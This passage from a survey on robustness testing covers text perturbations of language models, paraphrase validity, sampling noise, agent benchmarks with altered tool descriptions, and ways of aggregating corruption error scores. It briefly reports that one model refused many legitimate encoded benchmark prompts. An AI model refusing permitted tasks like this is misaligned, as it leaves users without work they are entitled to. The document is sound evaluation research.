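Testers can alter characters, words, whole sentences, the prompt (the full text given to a language model), the details of a problem, or what a tool returns to the model. Where possible, the examples in the table are altered versions of the question "Which metal is liquid at room temperature?"

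| Level | Change | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Typing error | Which meatl is liquid at room temperature? |
| Characters | Recognition error by a scanner | Which rnetal is liquid at roorn temperature? |
| Words | Synonym | Which metal is fluid at room temperature? |
| Words | Dialect (Scots) | Whit metal is liquid at room temperature? |
| Sentence | Paraphrase | At room temperature, one metal is a liquid. Name it. |
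| Sentence | Irrelevant addition | My exam is on Friday. Which metal is liquid at room temperature? |
| Prompt | Order of the options | "A. Mercury, B. Iron" becomes "A. Iron, B. Mercury" |
| Problem | Names and numbers | "Mia buys 3 boxes of 12 eggs" becomes "Omar buys 4 boxes of 15 eggs" |
| Tool output | Missing unit | A weather service returns "14" instead of "14 °C" |

Some of these changes alter the expected output. Reordering the options changes the correct letter from A to B, and the new numbers change the count of eggs from 36 to 60, so the tester has to update the expected answer. When the temperature is missing its unit, the best response may be to ask for the unit or check it.

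### Measuring the strength of an edit

The simplest measures count changes. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Testers can divide it by the length of the text, or count the share of words changed or the number of edits stacked on one input. All of these counts can rank two edits in the wrong order. Take the sentence "The doctor says this medicine is now safe for young children" and two altered versions:

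- One word: The doctor says this medicine is not safe for young children
- Ten typos: Te doctr sayys ths medcinne is now saffe forr yung childrn

| Measure | One word | Ten typos |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 1 | 10 |
| Share of the 60 characters | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Words changed | 1 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Stacked edits | 1 | 10 |
| May young children take it? | Changes from yes to no | Still yes |

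Embedding similarity is meant to measure meaning instead. A network turns each text into a vector, and the tester compares the directions of the two vectors. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that embedding similarity agreed with people's judgements of meaning better than BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a software catalogue of 68 text perturbations, compared embedding similarity and edit distance with a language model's judgements of whether the meaning had survived. The correlations were 0.57 and −0.37, respectively. Tran therefore suggests using edit distance only to confirm that the text has changed, and a separate judge to assess its meaning.

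Neither check is reliable on its own. TextFooler, a program that swaps words for synonyms, accepts a swap only if the embeddings stay similar enough. Morris and colleagues show that it still changed "riveting" to "baffling" in a film review, and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike". Tran's judge accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins with "Why did the capital of France", though the two questions are very unlikely to have the same answer.

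The number of edits is a useful severity scale for only some types of edit. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) increased the number of edits per prompt for Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B. Accuracy fell fairly steadily with more typos. Extra spaces and blank lines at the ends of the prompt had little effect at any number, but quotation marks there caused sharp drops at higher numbers. When two different edits were combined, their order mattered, as it does for blur and noise. In these tests, run on the smaller Qwen3-8B, the worst pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%.

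### CheckList

Ribeiro and colleagues designed CheckList so that testers would not have to rely on whichever edits came to mind. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as vocabulary, negation or coping with typing errors, and whose columns are types of test. The three types are the invariance and directional tests described earlier and the minimum functionality test, which is a set of simple sentences with known answers, written to test one ability.

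Templates produce these sentences in bulk. The template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" with three negations, four verbs and five things gives 60 sentences, all of which should count as negative. To find more words for a slot, the tester can leave it blank in a sentence, have a language model suggest words, and keep the suitable ones.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment programs sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. Swapping two neighbouring letters changed the answer on 3.8% to 10.4% of tweets, depending on the system, and adding random web addresses or user names changed it on 7.4% to 24.8%. The systems' worst weakness was negation. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", RoBERTa failed 7.2% of the time and the other four failed 85% to 100% of the time. The first two tests could not have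 revealed this weakness because they are invariance tests, which only check whether the answer stays the same, and a system that ignores "wasn't" can still pass them.

BERT and RoBERTa scored 92.7% and 94.8% on a standard sentiment test. In a study with practitioners, those who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not. The failure rates for typos apply to programs from 2019 and 2020, but the method doesn't depend on the model.

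### Rewordings that change the meaning

Automatic rewording often breaks the assumption that the right answer stays the same. Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler and a similar program, GeneticAttack, both of which replace words until a classifier changes its answer. They asked people to compare each original with its altered version and rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed that an acceptable method should average at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, and 38% of the altered texts contained new grammatical errors.

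They then tightened TextFooler's similarity limits until people agreed that the edits preserved meaning, and added a grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Stricter limits also rule out some harmless edits, but much of the classifiers' apparent weakness came from edits that changed the text's meaning. *Elephant in the Room* found a similar problem with other attack methods, which often fooled a sentiment classifier by reversing the text's sentiment.

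Searching for failures causes part of the trouble, as it did with the image tools that Riccio and Tonella examined. Rewordings made without such a search keep their meaning more often. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase questions, then filtered the results with the same model and with a second network that checks whether two sentences imply each other. On about 1,250 pairs, people agreed with the filters 92% to 98% of the time. Romanou and colleagues report that 99.8% of their altered questions kept all the information needed for the answer, which is an easier standard to meet than keeping exactly the same meaning.

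Even a small share of bad paraphrases matters if a model must answer every paraphrase of a question correctly to get credit for it. If 5% of paraphrases change the question's meaning and each question has ten, about 40% of questions have at least one bad paraphrase.

### Prompt formats and templated mathematics problems

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews work from 2024 that found some of the largest effects in the literature. Sclar and colleagues changed only separators, capital letters and spacing, and found gaps of up to 76 points between equivalent formats. That figure is a maximum over many combinations, so it is a poor guide to the typical effect. Cao and colleagues found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions could change the models' ranking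 as well as their scores.

In the same year, Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic by turning school word problems into templates and filling them with new names and numbers. The set tests whether a model can solve a problem it has not seen in training. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) reports that accuracy dropped by up to 15% with new names and numbers, and by up to 65% when the problems also included an irrelevant clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues took these drops as a sign that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

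Kutakh repeated the simpler test, without irrelevant clauses, on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. The model scored 97.9% on the original problems and 96.6% on 1,000 variants. It went from right to wrong on 18 problems and from wrong to right on 5. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time, but the evidence is weaker than that because several variants come from the same original problem. Having the model write a program to solve each problem did not help, as 31 answers went from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right.

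Changing the numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps every number in its competition problems and alters only the presentation, for example by reversing the word order or interleaving two problems letter by letter. Each prompt includes instructions for undoing the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro handled these prompts well. Some open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, which counted as failures. The results measure the ability to decode a problem and then solve it, so they are weak evidence about the misspelled or clumsy questions that ordinary users type.

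### Spread across wordings on current models

Romanou and colleagues tested plausible edits on eight widely used benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most harmful edit in each group, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. Word-level edits include typos, missing small words and extra spaces. Padding puts spaces, blank lines or quotation marks around the prompt. Added context includes emotional phrases and made-up personas.

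| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal thinking) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Larger models are much more robust to padding but only slightly more robust to word-level edits. Each figure is the loss under the most harmful of several edits, so it would exceed zero even if the edits only shuffled the answers at random. Step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's loss under the most harmful word-level edits, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

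Paraphrasing does not always have a mild effect. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) measured losses of 6 to 10 points on school science questions for two models with 7 billion parameters. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o for their paraphrases and suggest that a strong model may tidy up a question and make it easier.

As with images, average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. Suppose two models each answer 80% of prompts correctly, with five wordings per question. Model G gets the same 80% of questions right in every wording, while model H gets every question right in four of its five wordings. Faghih and colleagues separate such models by measuring the share of questions answered correctly in at least one wording (the best case) and the share answered correctly in all wordings (a worst-of-k score). G scores 80% on both,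 while H scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

Romanou and colleagues express the same difference as a share of variance. They score each answer 1 or 0 and divide the total variance of the scores into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=V_{\text{item}}+V_{\text{prompt}}$$

$V_{\text{item}}$ comes from some questions being harder than others, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ comes from a model answering the same question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. The brittleness score is $V_{\text{prompt}}$ divided by the total, which gives 0 for G and 1 for H. The score was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

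Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, the newest of which were GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, on factual and mathematical questions. Average accuracy usually changed by 0 to 5 points between the original question and its paraphrases. GPT-4.1's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 94.0% to 89.7%. But in the worst case, the most common answer to the paraphrases differed from the answer to the original on 23% of questions.

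That figure also counts changes between a wrong answer and no answer. On one set of factual questions, GPT-3.5 changed its result on 21.8%, but it was right on only 9.1% of the originals and 6.8% of the majority answers. At most 15.9% of the questions can therefore have changed to or from a right answer, so at least 5.9% must have changed between a wrong answer and no answer.

Rankings can also change with the wording. In Romanou and colleagues' tests of six open models, a single edit changed the order in 63% of cases. Two models with nearly equal scores can swap places after a few answers change, so the rank correlations are more informative than this percentage. They ranged from 0.63 to 0.67 for quotation marks and blank lines, and from 0.87 to 0.91 for split words and extra spaces around punctuation.

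Scores for open-ended writing seem to be at least as sensitive to prompt wording. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores how unusual the structure of a model's writing is, compared six wordings of one prompt. Mistral Large 4's score ranged from 5.16 to 7.97, and the rank correlation between two wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Each model wrote only ten responses per wording, so some of this spread would appear even if the wording stayed the same.

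Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that separate robustness tests may deserve less attention, because a model that masters a task becomes consistent on it anyway. They ran nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets under 24 configurations, which varied the wording, the examples in the prompt and the randomness of the output. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer in all 24. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.

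On film reviews, every model scored 95% to 97%, and between 81% and 94% of answers stayed the same throughout. If errors were random and independent, only 33% to 54% of answers would have stayed the same, so the errors cluster on hard items. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) is consistent with this, as the strongest models scored 97% to 99% on a US law school admission test whether they received no special instructions, an expert role or a strict format.

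However, even on the easy film reviews, up to 19% of answers changed in at least one configuration. On one reading task, two OpenAI models with 20 and 120 billion parameters differed by one point in accuracy but scored 56% and 78% on consistency. Accuracy is a good first guess at consistency, but it would not have revealed the difference between those two models.

### Separating wording from repeated sampling

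A language model normally picks each token at random, with probabilities it calculates from the text so far, and a temperature setting controls how random the choice is. The same prompt can therefore produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time, so a careless tester may attribute a difference between answers to a change in wording when it came from this randomness.

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, however it is worded. If a tester tries five wordings once each, the chance of at least one wrong answer is $1-0.8^5$, or 67%. A wrong answer would make the model look sensitive to wording, although wording has no effect on its accuracy.

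Repeated runs can separate the two. Let $p_j$ be the true probability of a right answer in wording $j$, and $\hat p_j$ the share of right answers in $r$ runs. Then, across wordings,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_j)=\mathrm{Var}(p_j)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_j(1-p_j)]}{r}$$

The first term on the right is the effect of wording, and the second is the noise from sampling. If $p_j=0.8$ for every wording and each wording is run ten times, the noise alone gives the shares for a single question a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. A tester can estimate the noise term from the repeated runs and subtract it. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they describe $V_{\text{prompt}}$ as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

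Averaging over many questions reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) evaluated unchanged models on 30 competition problems, with 32 answers to each problem. When the whole evaluation was repeated with new random choices, the scores still had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points.

A search for wordings that make a model fail needs a control that asks the original question as many times as the search tries altered ones. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) ran this control and found that the altered questions still produced more failures. It then reran each wording that had caused a failure five more times, and the models kept failing on most of them.

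Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick the most likely token. This removes most of the noise, but it can exaggerate the effect of an edit. Suppose a harmless edit lowers the probability of the right option from 51% to 49%. The answer at temperature zero changes from right to wrong, while accuracy over many random draws would fall by only two percentage points.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, compared the effects of rerunning and rewording prompts at temperature zero. Gemini 3.5 Flash and two versions of Llama had to call the right software function with the right arguments in 150 tasks. Over ten identical runs, between one and four tasks changed their result. Across four wordings, which removed extra spaces or added neutral labels or instructions, each model's accuracy varied by no more than two points.

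Chen and colleagues conclude that wording causes 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning. This overstates the effect because they compare the spread of single answers across wordings with the spread of whole-test averages across reruns. Their figures imply that only 2 to 33 of 750 calls changed result between any two wordings. If both are measured as 150-task averages, wording causes about 0.9 times as much variation as rerunning for the larger Llama model, 1.4 times as much for Gemini and 5 times as much for the smaller Llama model.

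### Agents with altered instructions and tools

AI agents usually work by calling software tools and reading the results, and testers can alter any text the agent reads. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) includes typos and paraphrases in the user's request, reworded descriptions of tools and their parameters, an extra tool that looks suitable but is wrong, and a first tool call that times out.

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) organises such changes as a grid of 12 families. Each family alters the user's request, the written procedure, the context carried over from earlier steps, or the description of the tools, either by removing information, adding irrelevant information or making existing information incorrect. When information was missing, the agent could still succeed by asking a simulated user, who would supply it.

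Ten models were tested on two sets of 25 tasks. One set contains professional work, such as consulting and law, and gives partial credit. The other contains long tasks across several software applications, scored as pass or fail. The scores under perturbation are averages over the 12 families.

| Model | Professional, clean | Professional, altered | Software, clean | Software, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
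| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score on the professional tasks and lost the most points under perturbation. In the software tasks, leaving information out of the user's request did by far the most harm, while in the professional tasks several changes to the procedure were about equally harmful.

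The smaller differences in the table may be noise. Each model ran each clean task once, and one software task is worth four points, so an unlucky clean run shifts the comparison with all 12 families. The 41-point drop for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is much harder to explain by chance. The 34.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol cannot result from 25 pass-or-fail tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote the alterations, which may have made them easier for it to handle.

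Xu and colleagues read the records of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the clean task and failed the altered one. The agent never remarked that anything might be wrong in 27 of them, and it did not suspect the input in any. Its most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a false value and use it in later steps. Some of the 30 failures may have little to do with the alteration, since an agent that solves a task half the time will fail about half of its reruns even when nothing is altered. The runs with false values are better evidence of the alteration's effect, because they show how it entered the result.

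Success rates also don't measure increases in token use. Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens on average in successful runs when Xu and colleagues altered the input. The median barely changed, so a few very long runs caused the increase.

For the same model, the smallest edits to the tools did the most harm. Rewriting a tool's description, for example to claim that it reads only certain types of file, lowered the success rate by 21.1 percentage points. Removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 points, and adding a nonexistent one by 4.3. A false description causes no error message to alert the agent, whereas a call to a missing tool fails visibly. However, each edit type had only 19 to 23 cases, so the drops correspond to a net loss of four successes for the rewritten descriptions and one for each of the other edits.

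*ToolRobustBench* (2026) has many more cases (15,456 altered tasks), but its tools are deterministic local simulations. Agents that did well on clean tasks succeeded much less often on altered ones, with the largest drops when the alteration affected what a tool returned. When two kinds of alteration occurred together, the loss from the more harmful one alone did not predict the combined loss.

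## Turning many test results into one score

ImageNet-C produces 75 error rates for each network. Ranking networks requires combining these rates into a single number, and the method used can decide which network comes first.

### Corruption error and mCE

Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of pictures that a network $f$ misclassifies under corruption type $c$ at severity level $s$. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the errors over the five levels and divide by AlexNet's sum:

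$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

This is the corruption error for one type, and the mean corruption error (mCE) is its average over the 15 types. Both usually appear as percentages, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition. Under JPEG compression, ResNet-50 misclassified about 46.7% of the pictures and AlexNet 60.7%, so ResNet-50's corruption error is 77. ResNet-50's mCE is 76.7.

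The division adjusts for difficulty, since AlexNet's average error ranged from 56.5% for brightness to 92.3% for impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich add that any baseline would work, even one that gets every picture wrong, in which case the mCE is the plain average error. Other tests use different baselines. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, uses the image network VGG16-BN, and *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* uses SeasonalNaive, a simple method that repeats the value from one season earlier. Scores computed with different baselines are not comparable.

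### Fewer errors but a larger loss

Since accuracy on clean and on damaged photographs tends to rise together, the mCE partly rewards clean accuracy. To measure only the loss, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each network's clean error first:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

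JPEG compression raised ResNet-50's error by about 22.8 percentage points and AlexNet's by 17.2, so ResNet-50's relative corruption error is about 132, although it made fewer errors than AlexNet. Its relative mCE, the average of this score over all 15 corruption types, is 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that higher clean accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE.

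Other common measures disagree in the same way. All the figures in this table come from the errors that Hendrycks and Dietterich published:

| Measure | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | Which looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error on corrupted pictures | 78.9% | 61.0% | ResNet-50 |
| mCE | 100 | 76.7 | ResNet-50 |
| Accuracy lost, in points | 35.4 | 37.1 | AlexNet |
| Relative mCE | 100 | 105.0 | AlexNet |
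| Share of clean accuracy retained | 37% | 51% | ResNet-50 |
| Corrupted error divided by clean error | 1.8 | 2.6 | AlexNet |

Counting lost accuracy points favours weak networks, because AlexNet can lose at most the 56.5 points it has. Dividing by a network's clean error favours them even more. A network that goes from 1% error to 10% gets a ratio of 10, while one that goes from 40% to 60% gets 1.5. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), which tests networks on microscope images of tissue, calls this ratio the "relative corruption error". Wang and colleagues use the same name for Hendrycks and Dietterich's measure, so readers have to check the formula.

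An engineer choosing a network to use needs to know its error on the pictures it will process, whatever its clean score. The loss in accuracy under corruption is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a new design adds robustness beyond its gain in clean accuracy. ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50 with parallel branches, was one of the designs that did, with an mCE of 68.2 and a relative mCE of 88.6.

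Relative mCE can also depend heavily on the corruption types that raised the reference network's error least, because each type's score is divided by that increase. The small network SqueezeNet lost about 39 percentage points of accuracy under JPEG compression, which gives a relative corruption error of 229. That one type accounts for nearly half of the gap between SqueezeNet's relative mCE of 117.9 and AlexNet's 100.

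A score that compares a network only with itself can instead miss a general loss of accuracy. If a change to a forecasting model doubles both its clean and its corrupted error, the ratio between them stays the same. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* notes that comparing with a fixed reference reveals the loss, but argues that a score for comparing architectures should not depend on someone's choice of reference.

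### How a divisor changes the ranking

Suppose model A misclassifies 40% of noisy pictures and 50% of foggy ones. Model B misclassifies 55% and 38%, and the reference model 90% and 60%. The plain mean favours A, by 45.0 to 46.5. After division by the reference, the scores are

$$A:\ \tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{40}{90}+\tfrac{50}{60}\Big)=0.639,\qquad B:\ \tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{55}{90}+\tfrac{38}{60}\Big)=0.622$$

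and B is ahead. A leads by 15 points on noise and B leads by 12 on fog. The division makes A's lead worth 15/90, or 0.167, and B's worth 12/60, or 0.200. A point of fog error now counts 1.5 times as much as a point of noise error, because the reference happened to cope better with fog.

Now add a second type of noise on which all three models make the same errors as on the first. The scores become 0.574 for A and 0.619 for B, so A is ahead again. Each method amounts to a weight on fog:

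| Method | Weight on fog | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, noise and fog | 50% | 45.0 | 46.5 | A |
| Divided by the reference | 60% | 0.639 | 0.622 | B |
| Divided by the reference, two noises and fog | 43% | 0.574 | 0.619 | A |

B is ahead whenever fog has more than 15/27, or 55.6%, of the weight. In the mCE, a point of error under brightness counts 1.6 times as much as a point under impulse noise, only because AlexNet made fewer errors under brightness. The formula works with any baseline, but the choice of baseline can change the ranking of two close models.

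Computer engineers ran into this problem when they compared the speed of machines. Suppose network P has errors of 20% and 80% on two types, and network Q has 40% on both. Dividing P by Q gives ratios of 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25. Dividing Q by P gives 2 and 0.5, which also average 1.25. Each network looks less robust than the other. *How not to lie with statistics*, a paper on summarising such benchmarks, recommends the geometric mean, which multiplies the $n$ ratios and takes the $n$th root. The textbook supplement *Choosing the Right Mean* explains why the reference then stops mattering:

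$$\Big(\prod_{c}\frac{E_c}{r_c}\Big)^{1/n}=\frac{\big(\prod_c E_c\big)^{1/n}}{\big(\prod_c r_c\big)^{1/n}}$$

Here $r_c$ is the reference's error. The denominator on the right-hand side is the same for every model, so it cannot change their order. A has a geometric mean of 44.7 and B has 45.7, so A ranks ahead whichever reference is used. But the geometric mean is not an error rate that any user will see. It counts a fall from 2% to 1% as much as a fall from 80% to 40%, and adding a second type of noise to the test still changes it.

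### Equal weights as a claim about frequency

A weighted average of error rates equals the error rate in use if each weight is the share of inputs with that type and level of damage. Using equal weights therefore means assuming that all types are equally common and that level 5 is as common as level 1. If one damaged picture in ten is foggy and the rest are noisy, A misclassifies 41.0% of them and B 53.3%. If eight in ten are foggy, A misclassifies 48.0% and B 41.4%. A tester who doesn't know the frequencies can still use equal weights, but the score then summarizes performance on the test and doesn't estimate the error rate in use.

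The mCE also leaves out errors on clean pictures. DenseNet-121 has a lower mCE than ResNet-50 (73.4 against 76.7), but its error rate on clean pictures is 1.7 points higher. If its lead in mCE is spread evenly over the corruption types, its error rate on corrupted pictures is about 2.6 points lower, and it would make fewer errors overall only where roughly 40% or more of the pictures are corrupted.

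Weighting every perturbation type equally gives more weight to groups that contain more types, as with the eight overlapping types that Laugros and colleagues found in ImageNet-C. According to *Weights*, a guide to building composite indices, combining correlated indicators can count the same thing twice. Including the second noise in the example has the same effect.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed Nash averaging to remove the effect of copies. The method treats the results as a game in which one player picks models and the other picks tasks, and takes the weights from the game's equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy. For A and B, the player who picks tasks would choose fog 55.6% of the time, with or without a second noise. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that testers can therefore include every available task without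 first removing duplicates.

But 55.6% is the weight at which A and B tie, so the method does not help anyone choose between them. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects more broadly that if copying a task has no effect, a tester cannot give more weight to tasks that matter more. A road operator who knows that fog is common, for example, would want to give fog tests more weight.

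### Mean rank and worst family

Mean rank avoids units because the tester ranks the models on each family or data set and averages the ranks. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, did this for four small networks on seven sets of medical images, which they scored in two different units. They corrupted the images with noise, blur, brightness and contrast changes, JPEG compression and blanked-out patches. On the corrupted images, the network ZACH-ViT had the best mean rank, 1.57, and ABMIL was third with 3.14. ABMIL retained the largest share of its clean score, 0.96 against 0.92 for ZACH-ViT, but its clean score was lower. On one set of tissue images, ABMIL kept 98% of its clean score but scored only 0.253, while the best network, TransMIL, scored 0.501.

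Ranks discard the size of a difference. ZACH-ViT beat TransMIL by 0.001 on chest X-rays and lost to it by 0.058 on the tissue images, and each result moved the rank by one place. A rank also depends on which other models are compared. Suppose model G beats model H on two families out of three, giving them mean ranks of 1.33 and 1.67. Adding two models that rank below both on the first two families, but between H and G on the third, changes G's mean rank to 2.00 and leaves H's at 1.67, which puts H ahead of G.

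The error on the worst family is the easiest of these measures to explain, and adding a second noise with the same errors does not change it. A scores better on it, with a worst error of 50% against B's 55%. After the errors are divided by the reference, B scores better, with 0.633 against 0.833. Like other worst-case scores, it ignores how often each family occurs.

### How a recent robot benchmark reports its results

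Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven robot-control models like those in *Eva-VLA*. They ran 40 simulated tasks under 22 perturbations at three severity levels, with five random starts for each task. Each model therefore had 13,200 perturbed runs and 200 clean ones. The perturbations fall into five domains, with 10 in vision, 4 in language, 3 in proprioception (the robot's readings of its own position), 3 in action and 2 in environment. Each perturbation has equal weight, so vision makes up 45% of the total and environment 9%. The table gives success rates in percent.

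| Model | Clean | Altered | Points lost | Share retained | Weakest domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 62.7 | 34.3 | 64.6 | 56.2 (vision) |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 59.5 | 36.0 | 62.3 | 49.7 (proprioception) |
| CogACT | 94.0 | 58.3 | 35.7 | 62.1 | 55.2 (language) |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 57.4 | 37.6 | 60.4 | 53.5 (proprioception) |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 49.7 | 45.3 | 52.3 | 39.8 (proprioception) |
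| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 48.6 | 43.9 | 52.6 | 41.7 (proprioception) |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 50.2 | 31.2 (vision) |

AVA-VLA lost the most points, but UniVLA retained the smallest share of its starting score because it started 16 points lower. TBD-VLA ranks second by total score but fourth by the score on its weakest domain. Giving the five domains equal weight, however, raises UniVLA's score by 4.6 points without changing the order of the seven models.

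An engineer would learn most from the profile and the severity curves. π0.5 leads the table, but it succeeded in only 0.5% of runs at the strongest level of motion blur and in none at the strongest defocus blur, while TBD-VLA succeeded in 64.5% and 55.5%. When the position readings were missing altogether, π0.5 succeeded in 70.5% of runs and TBD-VLA in 0.5%. These results favor TBD-VLA for a robot with a fast-moving arm and π0.5 for one with unreliable joint sensors.

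Chen, Li and colleagues recommend reporting clean and altered success first, then the retained share with the clean score used to calculate it, then the profiles by domain and perturbation, and finally the severity curves. They describe the overall score as a summary of "a specified test mixture", and add that a robot with frequent communication delays may need a different mixture.

There is some reason to doubt the clean scores here. JPEG compression at quality 90, a very mild setting, lowered the success rate of π0.5 by 22.5 percentage points and that of AVA-VLA by 34. π0.5 also succeeded in 75.5% of runs with one distracting object on the table and in 93.0% with five. Such a large loss under nearly every mild change may come from something that all the altered runs share and the clean runs lack. Running the perturbation code with its strength set to zero would test this. If π0.5 scored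 75% in that run instead of its clean score of 97%, its retained share would be 84% instead of 65%. An error in the clean score affects every measure based on loss, but not the altered success rates themselves.

### One number or a profile

The best argument for a single score is that its formula is fixed before anyone sees the results, so developers can't pick out only those that suit them. Balduzzi and colleagues observe that such cherry-picking, deliberate or accidental, becomes more likely as the number of tests grows. A single score also lets researchers track progress over the years and gives developers a reason to work on robustness.

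A single score encourages developers to optimize whatever its formula rewards, and it lets a gain on noise offset a loss on fog. Smith (1988) warned, in a paper on measuring computer speed, that single-number measures can grossly distort actual performance. Saisana and Tarantola (2002), writing about indices that compare countries, say that such totals may invite simplistic conclusions. They recommend using the totals together with their components and making the choice of components and weights transparent.

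Reporting both the total and the profile takes almost no extra work, since the tester has to compute the profile to get the total. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) reports the mCE, the plain average error and the error on each of the 15 corruption types for every network it compares. Readers can then see whether the mCE's divisor changed the ranking, and can apply their own weights. Unless one model does better on every type, the ranking by total score holds only for readers who accept the score's weights.

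### What the margin of error should cover

Most published margins of error cover only part of the uncertainty. With 50,000 photographs, chance in the choice of photographs moves an accuracy by about 0.2 points, which is usually negligible, but it matters more in small tests. The 13,200 altered runs in LIBERO-MOR start from only 200 situations, so they are far from independent. The standard error of each model's total would be 0.4 points if the runs were independent, and 3.5 points if they were only as informative as 200 independent runs. The 1.2-point difference between TBD-VLA and CogACT could therefore be real or noise, and Chen, Li and colleagues leave finer estimates to later work.

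Scores also vary with training, because the same design trained twice gives two different networks. *uTHCD-C* trained and tested each design on five different splits of its data. EfficientNet scored 0.91 and GoogLeNet 0.98, each with a standard deviation of 0.16, so their order could easily change. The reference network, VGG16-BN, always scores 1.00 with a deviation of zero, because the test divides its errors by themselves. Its own variation shows up in the other networks' deviations instead.

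The choice of perturbation families often matters more than either of these, and margins of error rarely include it. ResNet-50's corruption errors for the 15 types range from 57 to 89, so it beats AlexNet, which scores 100 on every type, however the types are weighted. But its relative corruption errors range from 62 for brightness to 146 for elastic transformation. Removing elastic transformation and JPEG compression lowers its relative mCE from 105.0 to 99.8, so it no longer appears less robust than AlexNet on this measure.

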